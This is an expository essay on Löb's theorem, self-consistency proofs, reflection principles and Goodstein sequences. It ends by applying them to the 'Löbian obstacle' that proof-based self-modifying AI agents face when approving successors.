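Ahrenbach applies the argument to the standard logics of belief. The most common, KD45, assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction, and that the agent believes this. If we allow self-referential sentences into the language, Löb's theorem shows that the agent does believe a contradiction. Ahrenbach thinks we cannot avoid the problem by banning such sentences, because people reason about them, and proposes weaker axioms instead. This is a good objection to KD45 as a logic for ideal reasoners who can refer to their own beliefs, but it does not show that people who think they are consistent are in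 danger of believing a contradiction. Nobody believes every tautology or keeps track of all their beliefs, so people do not meet the conditions of the theorem. A program that searches for proofs comes much closer to meeting them.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

A theory can prove its own consistency if it fails one of the theorem's conditions. One way is to weaken its arithmetic, but giving up induction is not enough. The very weak theory Q has no induction and keeps only some basic facts about addition and multiplication. The lecture notes *Second Incompleteness Theorem* report that Q still can't prove its own consistency, and credit the delicate argument for this mainly to Alex Wilkie.

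The logician Dan Willard found theories that can prove their own consistency. They take subtraction and division as basic operations in place of addition and multiplication, and they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. If they keep the claim that every two numbers have a sum, their consistency statements cover only restricted kinds of proof, which do not use modus ponens freely. To cover ordinary proofs with modus ponens, Willard's theories must also give up that claim. Each theory has its consistency statement as an axiom, and the difficult part was showing that adding it does not produce a contradiction. Doing without these claims is a serious limitation, because so much of ordinary mathematics relies on sums and products existing.

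Another way is to keep PA and change the provability predicate. For example, we might count a proof only if no proof of the opposite conclusion is as short or shorter. In a version that Solomon Feferman studied in 1960, a proof counts only if the axioms up to the longest one it uses are consistent. If PA is consistent, every proof passes both tests, so the new predicates apply to exactly the same sentences as the old one. PA can prove that 0 = 1 satisfies neither of them.

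Whittle objects that this trivialises the question. Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of arithmetic was inconsistent, but applying the same tests to its proofs makes it "consistent" too. To learn whether the tests mask an inconsistency, we have to ask whether the theory would be consistent without them, and PA cannot prove that it would.

### Whittle's new predicate

Whittle instead adds a new predicate, Pr, to a theory that we already accept. Pr is intended to mean "provable in the extended theory". One rule lets us infer from φ that φ is provable, and another lets us infer from "not φ" that φ is not provable. There is also an axiom that whatever follows logically from provable sentences is provable.

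The extended theory can prove its own consistency in a few steps. It proves "not 0 = 1", so by the rule for negations it proves that 0 = 1 is not provable. By the axiom, if some sentence and its negation were both provable, 0 = 1 would be provable too, so no sentence and its negation are both provable. The theory satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. Whittle also describes a theory that satisfies all three conditions and proves its own consistency, but it can express too little about its own sentences to construct anything like G.

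Whittle grants that D3 is desirable, but argues that we cannot have every property we want, just as no language can contain a truth predicate with all the properties we expect. This is a fair correction to the common claim that no reasonable theory can prove its own consistency. But the proof gives us little reason to believe its conclusion. Inferring from "not φ" that φ is not provable is safe only if the theory never proves both φ and "not φ", and Whittle justifies this rule by appealing to the theory's consistency. The proof is therefore close to a rule-circular argument, and we could give the same short proof in an inconsistent theory.

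### Artemov's selector proofs

Sergei Artemov's more radical proposal, which first appeared in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), is that PA can prove its own consistency and that the usual formula does not express it properly. He takes PA's consistency to be a series of statements (0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on), whereas the formula is a single claim about all numbers. PA has unintended models with additional, infinite "numbers". In some of these models, an infinite number satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1, although it codes no actual proof.

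In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) gives a two-part proof of the series. The first part is a procedure, called a selector, that takes any number n and produces a PA-proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. The second is a single PA-proof that the selector always succeeds.

The selector first measures how complex the sentences in a given proof are. PA has a truth formula for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, though it has none for all sentences at once. Using the formula for the right level, the selector shows that the axioms in the proof are true and that the rules preserve truth. Every line is therefore true, so 0 = 1, which is false, does not occur in the proof. More complex proofs require more of PA's induction axioms. If some fixed, finite set of axioms were enough for all of them, a result of Gadsby's would give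 a proof of the usual consistency formula, contradicting Gödel's theorem.

Artemov accepts that PA cannot prove the usual formula. PA proves that every statement in the series is provable. To conclude that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, PA would have to infer the truth of these statements from their provability, which it has no general way of doing.

The main difficulty is that selector proofs are too easy to find. Gadsby explains that a theory has a selector proof of another theory's consistency exactly when it can prove that its own consistency implies the other's. When the two theories are the same, this implication is trivial. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) gives an example of a selector that exploits this. If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this. If n does code one, the selector uses the contradiction to derive the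 statement that n does not. PA can prove that this selector always succeeds, but it would succeed just as well for an inconsistent theory.

Artemov rules out such selectors by requiring a genuine mathematical argument behind the formal one, and replies that the standard approach also depends on informal judgement, because we have to reject predicates with consistency built in. That reply is reasonable, but the reassurance then comes from the argument that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, which will convince only people who already accept PA's axioms. Artemov also shows that selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, so PA still cannot prove the soundness statements it could not prove before.

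### Giving up modus ponens

Priest thinks an axiom system for arithmetic should be able to prove its whole soundness schema, which says that the sentences it can prove are true. To prove something is to establish it, so the schema seems correct by the meaning of "prove". For a system to prove the schema, some step in Löb's proof would have to fail, and Priest finds modus ponens the most promising step to give up.

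Logicians have constructed theories of this kind that prove every truth of arithmetic and every sentence in their soundness schemas. These theories also prove both G and its negation, but in their logic a contradiction does not imply every sentence. However, such a theory can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" without having a general rule for inferring φ from that statement and "φ is provable".

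## Adding soundness as a new axiom, compared with the Tortoise's hypotheticals

If PA is sound, all the sentences in its soundness schema are true, but PA proves only those whose conclusions it already proves. An obvious remedy is to add the rest as axioms. Achilles did something similar each time he wrote another hypothetical in his notebook, and in both cases there is always another statement to add. Unlike Achilles, though, the logician who adds soundness statements can prove new theorems.

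### From PA to PA+1 and beyond

Let PA+1 be PA together with every sentence of the form □φ → φ, where □ means "provable in PA". PA+1 is stronger than PA because it proves Gödel's sentence G, which PA proves equivalent to "not □G". One of the new axioms is □G → G, so □G would imply G, and therefore "not □G". This contradiction lets PA+1 prove "not □G", which is equivalent to G. PA+1 also proves that PA is consistent, because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is another of its axioms.

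Whittle used the same steps to show that a theory containing its own soundness schema is inconsistent, since such a theory also proves □G once it has proved G. There is no contradiction here, because □ refers to proofs in PA and the proof of G is in PA+1.

But PA+1 has its own provability predicate, and Löb's theorem applies to it as it does to PA. We can add the soundness schema of PA+1 to get PA+2, then add that of PA+2 to get PA+3, and so on. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, traces such sequences to Alan Turing's 1939 work. Feferman developed the general theory in 1962.

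The sequence continues after all the finite stages. Ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, or ω·2. The theory PA+ω combines the axioms of all the theories PA+n. It cannot prove its own soundness schema either, and adding that schema gives PA+ω+1.

Feferman proved that, with a somewhat stronger schema, every true sentence of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage. At the infinite stages, the list of earlier theories can be described in the language of arithmetic in many ways, and Feferman chose a description to suit the sentence being proved. The result is less useful than it sounds because knowing that the description is correct can be as hard as knowing that the sentence is true.

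Yudkowsky's essay *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (2008) discusses PA+1, which adds to PA the soundness schema for PA, stating that whatever PA proves is true. This seems safe to add, since nobody has ever found a false theorem of PA. Yudkowsky says that one theory trusts another if it proves the other's soundness schema. PA+1 trusts PA but not itself, and he argues that this is why Löb's theorem does not make it prove every sentence, as it might seem to. A theory that had PA's axioms and also trusted itself, which he calls Self-PA, would prove every sentence.

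He compares the theories to calculators. PA is like an ordinary calculator, which works out that 2 + 3 is 5. Self-PA is like a calculator that displays whatever it itself displays when someone enters 2 + 3, so it would be correct even if it displayed 54. PA+1 is like a calculator that works out what the ordinary one displays, and shows 5.

The third calculator is only as reliable as the first, and PA+1 likewise depends on PA's soundness. Consistency would not be enough. Since PA doesn't prove its own consistency, we can add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA without producing a contradiction. Halbach points out that the resulting theory is inconsistent with its own consistency statement. Adding that theory's soundness schema would therefore let us prove 0 = 1.

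### Goodstein sequences

G and the consistency statement are about PA's own proofs, but soundness principles also help prove theorems about ordinary numbers. A well-known example is a theorem by the British logician Reuben Goodstein.

We first write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and so on. For example, 20 is 2⁴ + 2², and 4 is 2², so 20 becomes 2^(2²) + 2². To continue the sequence, we replace the base by the next number wherever it occurs, then subtract 1 (Fernández and Weiermann, 2020).

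Suppose we start from 3, which is 2 + 1. Replacing 2 by 3 gives 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 gives 3. Replacing 3 by 4 and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. This 3 contains no 4 to replace, so the remaining steps only subtract 1, giving 2, 1 and 0.

Starting from 4 looks much less promising:

| Number | Base | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 3 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
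| 41 | 4 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 5 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 6 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The Goodstein sequence that starts from 20 jumps to over seven trillion in one step. Yet Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches zero. The one that starts from 4 takes so many steps to get there that the number of steps has more than 120 million digits.

The right-hand column shows why, as MathWorld describes. Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, because ω replaces the base whatever it is, but subtracting 1 always makes the ordinal smaller. Between 60 and 83, for example, the number grows while the ordinal drops from ω²·2 + ω·2 to ω²·2 + ω + 5. Ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so the sequence must reach zero.

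PA can use this argument for any particular starting number, representing the ordinals by code numbers. For a sequence starting at 4, it needs only the ordinals up to ω^ω. Starting at 16, which is 2^(2²), requires ordinals up to ω^(ω^ω), and the towers get taller as the starting number grows. The first ordinal above all these towers is ε₀. Gentzen showed that PA proves the induction principle it needs for each ordinal below ε₀, but not for ε₀ itself. In *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (1982), Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove that all Goodstein sequences reach zero.

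PA can, however, prove "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m reaches zero", because there is a general recipe for writing these proofs. To conclude that every sequence does reach zero, we need to infer that these statements are true from the fact that PA proves them. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2019) describes the same step from induction below ε₀ to induction up to ε₀.

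Proving Goodstein's theorem takes a stronger soundness principle than the one in PA+1. For each property P that arithmetic can express, the uniform schema states that, for every number n, if PA proves that n has P, then n has P. Adding this schema to PA is enough to prove the theorem. The schema in PA+1 is not enough, because it deals with one sentence at a time. If PA does not prove □φ → φ, then it does not prove φ either, so the statement "φ has no proof in PA" is true, and that statement implies □φ → φ. Every theorem of PA+1 therefore follows from PA and some true statements that particular sentences have no proof. Those statements do not help PA prove that sequences as long as Goodstein's all end.

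### Comparing the two lists

Someone who infers Z from A and B assumes that Z follows from them, and someone who uses PA assumes that what it proves is true. Achilles adds the first assumption as a premise, and the logician adds the second as an axiom, a reflection principle that Feferman wrote expresses "a certain trust" in the existing axioms. Anyone who reasons from the longer list then makes a further assumption about that list, which can also be stated.

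| | Carroll's hypotheticals | Soundness statements |
|---|---|---|
| Example | If A and B are true, Z must be true. | If PA proves φ, then φ. |
| Provable beforehand? | Yes, by logic alone | Only if PA proves φ |
| New theorems, given the usual rules | None | G, PA's consistency and others |
| Can adding it cause a contradiction? | No | Yes, if the theory is unsound |

The lists also continue for different reasons. Carroll's list grows because the Tortoise keeps asking for another hypothetical, though anyone with the usual rules of inference could stop after A and B without losing anything. The sequence of theories continues because Löb's theorem applies to each theory in it, and wherever we stop, we leave some truths unproved.

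PA has a counterpart to Achilles's hypotheticals. For any particular number n, it proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". Like C, each of these statements is about a single argument. The soundness statement for φ, which has no counterpart in Carroll's dialogue, covers all possible proofs of φ at once.

The Tortoise and PA therefore have almost opposite problems. The Tortoise accepts every conditional but never uses modus ponens, which would let it conclude Z. PA already has modus ponens and the other rules of ordinary logic, and any sentence it proves is a theorem whether or not it also proves the soundness statement for that sentence. But PA cannot prove the general conditional, its soundness schema.

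We can see this difference between rules and conditionals by adding a rule to PA that lets us infer φ once we have proved □φ. If PA is sound, the rule adds no new theorems, because whenever PA proves □φ, there is a proof of φ. (Rohit Parikh showed in 1971 that the rule can make some proofs much shorter.) But PA usually cannot prove the conditional □φ → φ. The deduction theorem does not let us derive it from the rule, because the rule applies only to theorems, not to assumptions. In Carroll's example, by contrast, anyone with the usual rules can move freely between the inference and the hypothetical.

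Simchen tried to end Carroll's list with a hypothetical that mentions itself. The equivalent here would be Self-PA, a theory that includes its own soundness schema. A more modest attempt chooses one sentence φ and adds the axiom "if PA with this axiom proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, the new theory proves φ, so adding the axiom is equivalent to adding φ itself. The axiom is redundant only if PA already proved φ. Simchen's hypothetical was likewise harmless only because Z already followed from A and B.

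Carroll's point about rules still holds at every stage of the sequence, because a soundness statement adds strength only if we can already draw conclusions from it. If we took away PA+1's rules of inference, □G → G would be one more sentence on the list, and we could not use it to prove G.

In his essay, Yudkowsky cautiously connects Löb's theorem with the problem of justifying one's own reasoning. He notes that he uses induction when he concludes that induction works. He has not been able to show this is inconsistent, and suspects it may be valid. He thinks the distinction between using a framework and talking about it matters here even if Löb's theorem "turns out not to apply directly". His caution is justified, because a person who concludes from experience that induction is reliable has not proved a soundness schema, and may be wrong without having contradicted themselves.

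The logician Jean-Yves Girard's view is closer to Carroll's. According to Nicolai and Piazza, Girard denies that reflecting on a system we accept has any epistemological value, because it relies on prior agreement about which axioms and rules to believe. He is right if the aim is to reassure someone who doubts PA, since PA+1 contains all of PA's axioms and would be no more convincing. But a person who already accepts PA and the uniform schema can use them to learn that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero. A reader who accepts A and B learns nothing comparable from the hypotheticals in Achilles's notebook.

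### Does accepting a theory commit us to its soundness?

Anyone who accepts A and B is committed to Z, because Z follows logically from them. PA's soundness doesn't follow from its axioms, but it would be odd to accept all of PA and doubt that its theorems are true. According to the implicit commitment thesis, accepting a theory commits us to further statements, such as its consistency or soundness, that we cannot derive from its axioms. Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, distinguish a stronger version of the thesis, on which we are obliged to accept these statements, from a weaker one, on which we are only entitled to.

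*Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* (Colclough 2024) discusses a paper in which Walter Dean challenges the thesis. Dean calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige us to accept anything beyond what its axioms imply. One of his examples is finitism as William Tait describes it. Tait's finitist accepts primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA, and can see that each of its principles is justified. But the finitist cannot survey all these principles without the general concept of a function, which finitism lacks. Nicolai and Piazza explain that adding the uniform schema to a theory even weaker than the finitist's yields every induction axiom of PA. If accepting a theory obliged us to accept that schema, the finitist would have to accept far more induction than finitism allows.

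Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures exactly the truths we can perceive from the concept of a natural number alone. On this view, Goodstein's theorem is true, but we need infinitary ideas to see that it is. This is somewhat plausible because the proof uses ordinals. Someone who holds Isaacson's view may accept the theorem for other reasons, but accepting PA doesn't oblige them to.

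Colclough, and Nicolai and Piazza, try to preserve a weaker thesis, that accepting PA commits us to statements in a richer language, such as the statement that PA's axioms are true. With suitably weak principles about truth, these statements imply no new theorems of arithmetic, so the thesis is compatible with Isaacson's view. But it gives up the commitments that would have made PA stronger.

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, accepts Dean's argument against an obligation and defends an entitlement, though only to believe that PA is consistent. Suppose a mathematician has good reason to believe PA's axioms and has never considered its consistency. Horsten describes how the mathematician could come to know it:

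1. The mathematician notices that they are disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
2. They realise that a contradiction in PA would make them give up some of its axioms. They must now either become less confident in the axioms or believe that PA is consistent.
3. They learn Gödel's coding and express this belief as a sentence of arithmetic.

Horsten thinks a mathematician who remains fully confident in the axioms is entitled to the new belief, even without an argument for it. It would be irrational to be certain of every axiom while treating a contradiction as a real possibility. But it can be reasonable to become less confident in the axioms instead, and Horsten knows mathematicians who would do so if the theory were standard set theory.

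The conclusion is only as well supported as the axioms. Horsten considers a person who believes whatever a guru teaches because they assume he is holy. This person could also notice their reliance on the guru and come to believe that he is reliable, but they would not be entitled to that belief. Halbach objects that nobody could pass a logic exam by giving Horsten's argument in place of a soundness proof. This is a little unfair, since Horsten does not offer it as a proof. But Halbach also points out that people have made bad mistakes in formulating logical systems, which is a good reason to want a proof where we can get one.

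Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, argues for the full soundness schema, "if φ is provable, then φ". We are mathematically certain of a statement if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Suppose we are certain of a theory's axioms but have grounds to doubt an instance of the schema. Then, in some plausible scenario, φ would be provable from the axioms but false. Some axiom would also be false in that scenario, so we would have grounds to doubt the axioms after all.

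We can therefore never be mathematically certain that a list of axioms of the usual kind proves exactly the statements of which we can be mathematically certain. If we were, we would also be certain that the list was consistent, which the list could not prove.

Brauer doubts that the argument extends to theories for which we have good but inconclusive evidence. A similar argument for ordinary justification would imply that nobody can justifiably believe an inconsistent theory. That seems too strong, since Frege presumably had some justification for his system before Russell found a contradiction in it. The original argument also assumes that whatever is provable from true axioms is true. Most people would grant this, but anyone who does already has most of what they need to prove the theory sound without appealing to certainty.

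Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), derive the uniform schema from two axioms about commitment. In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023), they summarise the derivation and extend it to repeated reflection. Roughly, the axioms are:

- **Invariance.** If a simple procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof in another, accepting the second theory commits us to whatever accepting the first would.
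- **Reflection.** If a very weak theory can show that "n has P" is an axiom of our theory for every number n, we are committed to "every number has P".

To derive the schema, we start from PA and add as an axiom, for each pair of numbers n and m, the statement "if n codes a proof that m has P, then m has P". PA already proves each of these statements, and a simple procedure finds the proofs, so the new list of axioms carries no commitments that PA lacks, by invariance. The list also commits us, by reflection, to the uniform schema for P, which says that for all n and m, if n codes a proof that m has P, then m has P.

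For PA, we can accept either axiom alone without committing ourselves to new theorems of arithmetic. It is surprising that together they imply so much, but reflection lets us go from statements about each number to a statement about all numbers, which PA cannot do for Goodstein sequences. Tait's finitist, who cannot survey all the principles they accept, would have reason to reject this step. The derivation therefore shows exactly where the finitist must disagree, without showing that the finitist is wrong.

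Cezary Cieśliński takes another approach, using the concept of believability. We start from the principle that whatever our theory proves is believable. From this and other principles, we show that the theory's soundness is believable, and then believe it unless we have reason not to. Głowacki and Łełyk prefer this approach to its main competitors, but argue that in its present form it does not do all that Cieśliński wanted, because it does not support the view that truth is an epistemically light notion.

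People can also use a theory as an instrument without believing its axioms. Castaldo and Głowacki, in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* (2024), argue that this still brings some commitments, though weaker ones.

Halbach objects to the whole thesis on the ground that accepting a reasonable theory might commit us to a contradiction. One example starts from PA with a truth predicate that obeys the usual rules for "not", "and" and "all", even in sentences about truth. This theory proves no false statement of arithmetic, and Halbach finds it reasonable. Suppose we add that everything this theory proves is true, then that everything the resulting theory proves is true, and so on. At every finite stage, all the theorems about arithmetic are true. But the theory that combines these stages is ω-inconsistent, which means that, for some property, it proves of each number separately that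 the number has the property and also proves that some number lacks it. Adding that everything this combined theory proves is true gives a contradiction.

The example depends on a truth predicate that applies to sentences about truth, and it doesn't affect the sequence that starts with PA. If PA is sound, then PA+1 adds only true sentences of arithmetic, so it is sound too, and the same is true of PA+2 and the later theories in the sequence. But the example shows that we can't assume that reflecting on a reasonable theory is always safe.

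Halbach suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". On his account, people who accept PA quickly assume that they may also talk about truth. They reason informally that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, conclude that the theorems are true, and then forget that they used anything besides PA. This fits Dean's examples, since Tait's finitist declines to use the additional concepts. It also explains why accepting PA's soundness seems so natural to everyone else. If Halbach is right, most people who accept PA have a good argument for its soundness, but that argument also depends on their beliefs about truth.

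## Approving a successor: the Löbian obstacle

People who accept PA can come to believe that it is sound, even if they have to draw on something besides PA. A program that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory has nothing else to draw on. In their 2013 paper on self-modifying AI, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that such a program runs into a problem when it considers building another program like itself.

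They were looking for tiling agents. A tiling agent approves a successor that shares its design, which approves another, and so on, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor. A successor may be a separate machine or the agent's own program after a rewrite.

In his announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains why the paper uses proof as its standard. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going catastrophically wrong, a series of a thousand rewrites has about a 63% chance of including a catastrophe. Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way, because if the axioms are true, the thousandth theorem is as reliable as the first. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the model is very far from how a realistic AI would work.

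### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose, for example, that such an agent controls two registers that can each hold a number. Its goal is to fill them with numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. It receives 20 points for a correct pair, 0 for leaving the registers undisturbed, and minus 1000 for anything else.

An action is called safe here if it reaches the goal or leaves the registers undisturbed. The agent may take an action only if it has found a proof, in its theory T, that the action is safe. To write two numbers in the registers, it must therefore prove that they have the right sum and product. The agent can prove this for 2 and 6, so it may write them and collect 20 points. It can't prove it for 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but multiply to 15.

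Caution is sensible with these payoffs, because guessing is better on average than doing nothing only if the guess is more than 98% likely to be right. But the criterion rules out any unproved action, however small the risk.

Suppose the agent can also build a successor, which uses the same theory and criterion but searches for proofs much faster. Building the successor is an action, so the agent, now a parent, needs a proof that building it is safe.

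As Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, if the parent could work out exactly what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. The parent therefore has to approve the design without knowing the particular actions that will result. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, compares the parent to the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. They could not predict its moves, but they understood how it searched for them, and so had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

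In the formal model, the parent follows the principle by reasoning only about "every action the successor performs" or "some action the successor performs", never about a specific action the parent has predicted.

### The parent's argument

The parent knows the successor's program and can argue as follows:

| | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If I build the successor, it will perform an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. | The successor's program |
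| 2 | If it performs no action, the registers stay undisturbed. | The successor's program |
| 3 | Suppose it performs some action b. Then T proves that b is safe. | 1 |
| 4 | **So b is safe.** | **Soundness schema**, applied to 3 |
| 5 | So b reaches the goal or leaves the registers undisturbed. | 4 and the meaning of "safe" |
| 6 | Either way, building the successor is safe. | 2 and 5 |

Every step except the fourth uses only facts about the program and ordinary logic. Step 4 moves from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", so the parent needs the soundness statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every action b that the successor might perform. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only for actions it already proves safe.

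One possible action is writing 3 and 5. T proves that this pair is wrong, so the soundness statement for it is equivalent to "T does not prove that 3 and 5 are a correct pair". An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that 3 and 5 are a correct pair. The statement therefore implies that T is consistent, which T cannot prove if it is consistent.

If T is sound, the successor will never write 3 and 5, so building it would do no harm. The parent still can't build it, because it has no proof of this. This is the Löbian obstacle. In a case this easy, the parent loses nothing, because it can write 2 and 6 itself. But if the problem is too hard for the parent and a faster successor would have found the answer, the parent leaves the registers alone and gets 0 points instead of 20.

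Unlike the Tortoise, the parent has the rules of inference and lacks only a premise. We can't add the premise as an axiom about T itself, because T would then contain its own soundness schema and be inconsistent, like Self-PA.

Replacing the premise with the rule that infers φ from □φ doesn't work either, because that rule applies only to theorems. In step 3, the parent has derived that T proves b to be safe only on the supposition that the successor performs b, where b stands for an action that nobody has yet chosen. The parent therefore needs the conditional to reach step 6.

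### What reading the program establishes

The parent cannot overcome this obstacle by examining the successor's code more closely. Even if it became certain that the proof checker accepted only correct proofs and that nothing else could write to the registers, this would support only steps 1 and 3, which were never in doubt. The parent would learn only that the successor's conclusions are theorems of T.

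In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found the same gap in a second model. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component called the suggester, which the designers don't fully trust. The suggester may propose another action, but it must include a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, and if it finds a mistake, it takes the fallback action.

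We can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. Either it takes the fallback action, or there is a proof that the action it takes is at least as good, and we believe what the theory proves. Suppose the suggester proposes rewriting the agent into a new one of the same kind. The old agent can inspect the new agent's source code and prove that the new agent will always take either its fallback action or an action that is provably at least as good. But to conclude that the new agent will do at least as well as its fallback, the old agent has to infer that what is provable is true.

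By Löb's theorem, if a theory could prove this soundness statement for itself, it would also prove that every possible action was at least as good as the new fallback, so the fallback would be the worst policy available.

One way around the obstacle is for the successor to hand over its proofs to the parent. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can't conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. Once checked, the proof serves as the machine's own proof of A. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the assistant could still be useful, but it could not act by itself, and the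 machine would have to read everything it produced.

Another way is to build a successor that calculates instead of relying on proofs. Suppose it writes two numbers only after calculating that their sum is 8 and their product is 12. The parent can prove that this successor is safe, because T proves that the successor's arithmetic gives correct answers. This method requires a calculation that settles whether an action is safe. For a goal such as preventing any future accident, there may be no such calculation, and the successor would have to reason about its actions in general terms.

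The obstacle therefore applies only to successors that act on proofs in a theory at least as strong as the parent's. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates the obstacle in saying that it forbids full certification of a successor, since a parent that reasons in PA+1 can fully certify a successor that reasons in PA.

The obstacle also differs from the better-known limits on what programs can determine about other programs. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given interesting behaviour. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) relates this theorem to its own result that no universal certifier of improvements can exist, and mentions the Löbian obstacle as a related difficulty. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. It can choose a successor design that is as easy to understand as it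 likes, and the obstacle remains even when it understands the design completely because the design is its own.

### A chain that runs out

The parent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let PA+1 now be PA with the uniform soundness schema, which covers statements about all numbers or all actions at once, and let each later theory add the uniform schema for the theory before it. A parent that reasons in PA+7 has the soundness statements for PA+6, so it can carry out step 4 for a successor that reasons in PA+6 and may build it.

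The parent doesn't have to consider what that successor might build. The successor builds a further agent only after proving in PA+6 that building it is safe, and the parent can infer that it really is safe, so one argument covers all the descendants.

But each descendant has to use a weaker theory than the last. The PA+6 agent can approve a successor that uses PA+5, and after seven steps we reach an agent that uses PA alone. This agent has no soundness statements to rely on, so it can't approve a successor by the same argument. Fallenstein and Soares, who start from standard set theory instead of PA, remark that an agent at the seventh level can rewrite itself only seven times.

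An agent could start with PA+ω, which contains the soundness schema for PA+n for every finite n. It could then approve a successor that uses any of these finite levels, such as PA+1,000,000, but not one that uses PA+ω. Its successor would therefore have to use a finite level, and each later successor would have to use a lower level than the one before it, as before.

Starting higher doesn't change this. An agent at PA+ω·2 could approve a successor at PA+(ω+1000), and its descendants could come down one level at a time, reaching PA+ω after a thousand rewrites. The agent at PA+ω would then have to choose a finite level for its successor. Every such chain ends because ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, which is also why Goodstein sequences always reach zero.

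The later agents are also less capable. An agent using PA+1 can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, so it can prove that a program that follows such a sequence and stops at zero will halt for any starting number. A successor using PA can prove this for each particular starting number, but it can't give a single proof that covers all of them. It will therefore refuse to approve a machine that accepts any starting number, although its parent would have approved it.

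The limit's practical importance is less clear. An agent that used one level per second would exhaust a million in less than twelve days. But a designer can specify a googol levels almost as easily as a million, and no machine will make a googol rewrites. The more serious objection is that the agent can never approve an exact copy of itself. Every successor must have a weaker theory than its parent, even if the only other change is one corrected line of code.

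The obstacle affects even an agent that leaves its program unchanged, because that is also a decision about which program will run next. Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that takes no action as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent. On this view, an agent that needed a proof before continuing to run could not approve of its own future self.

They argue that the Gödel machine has the same problem. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed it as a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that doing so is better than not doing so. A Gödel machine can't prove the consistency of another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It may also be unable to prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. Because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent, it can't rule out that, if it stays unchanged, it will one day use an inconsistency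 to "prove" that some policy is best. That policy might happen to be the best one, so the machine can't show that the rewrite it is considering would do better.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines a set of properties as tiling if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Because this definition doesn't mention proof, it separates two things that the 2013 model combines. An agent may have no wish to change its way of reasoning and still be unable to prove that a successor who reasons the same way is safe.

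### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted

Giving the first agent a long supply of soundness axioms was not the kind of solution they were looking for. They wanted an agent with four properties:

- **Indefinitely tiling trust.** The agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without the theories becoming weaker and weaker.
- **Coherent belief about generalisations.** If the agent knows that it can prove each instance of a general statement, it accepts the general statement.
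- **Trust on reflection.** If the agent knows that it can prove something, it is willing to act on it without first writing out the proof.
- **Equal trust in outside provers.** If another machine proves something in the same theory, the agent relies on the result as much as if it had found the proof itself.

Weaver's assistant shows what goes wrong without the last of these. The machine acts on A when it has proved A, but not when its assistant, an equally reliable prover, has done so. In the second case, the machine has only the theorem "A is provable", not A.

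Trust on reflection matters when a proof is too long to write out. In Weaver's example, the machine has a short proof that A is provable, and even a procedure for producing the proof of A, but the procedure would take an astronomical number of steps. The machine then knows that it could prove A, but it can't act on A.

The designer can easily fix both cases by changing the criterion of action so that a proof of "A is provable" permits the machine to do whatever A permits. The machine doesn't have to prove that its theory is sound, because the designer relies on the theory's soundness and writes this reliance into the program.

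But Weaver shows that the remedy is too weak. Suppose the machine proves "A is true or A is provable". We would say that it may act, because A is true in either case. Yet the machine may be unable to prove either half separately, so neither the old criterion nor the new one permits the action. The designer could add this kind of statement to the list, but would need a principle for deciding what else belongs there.

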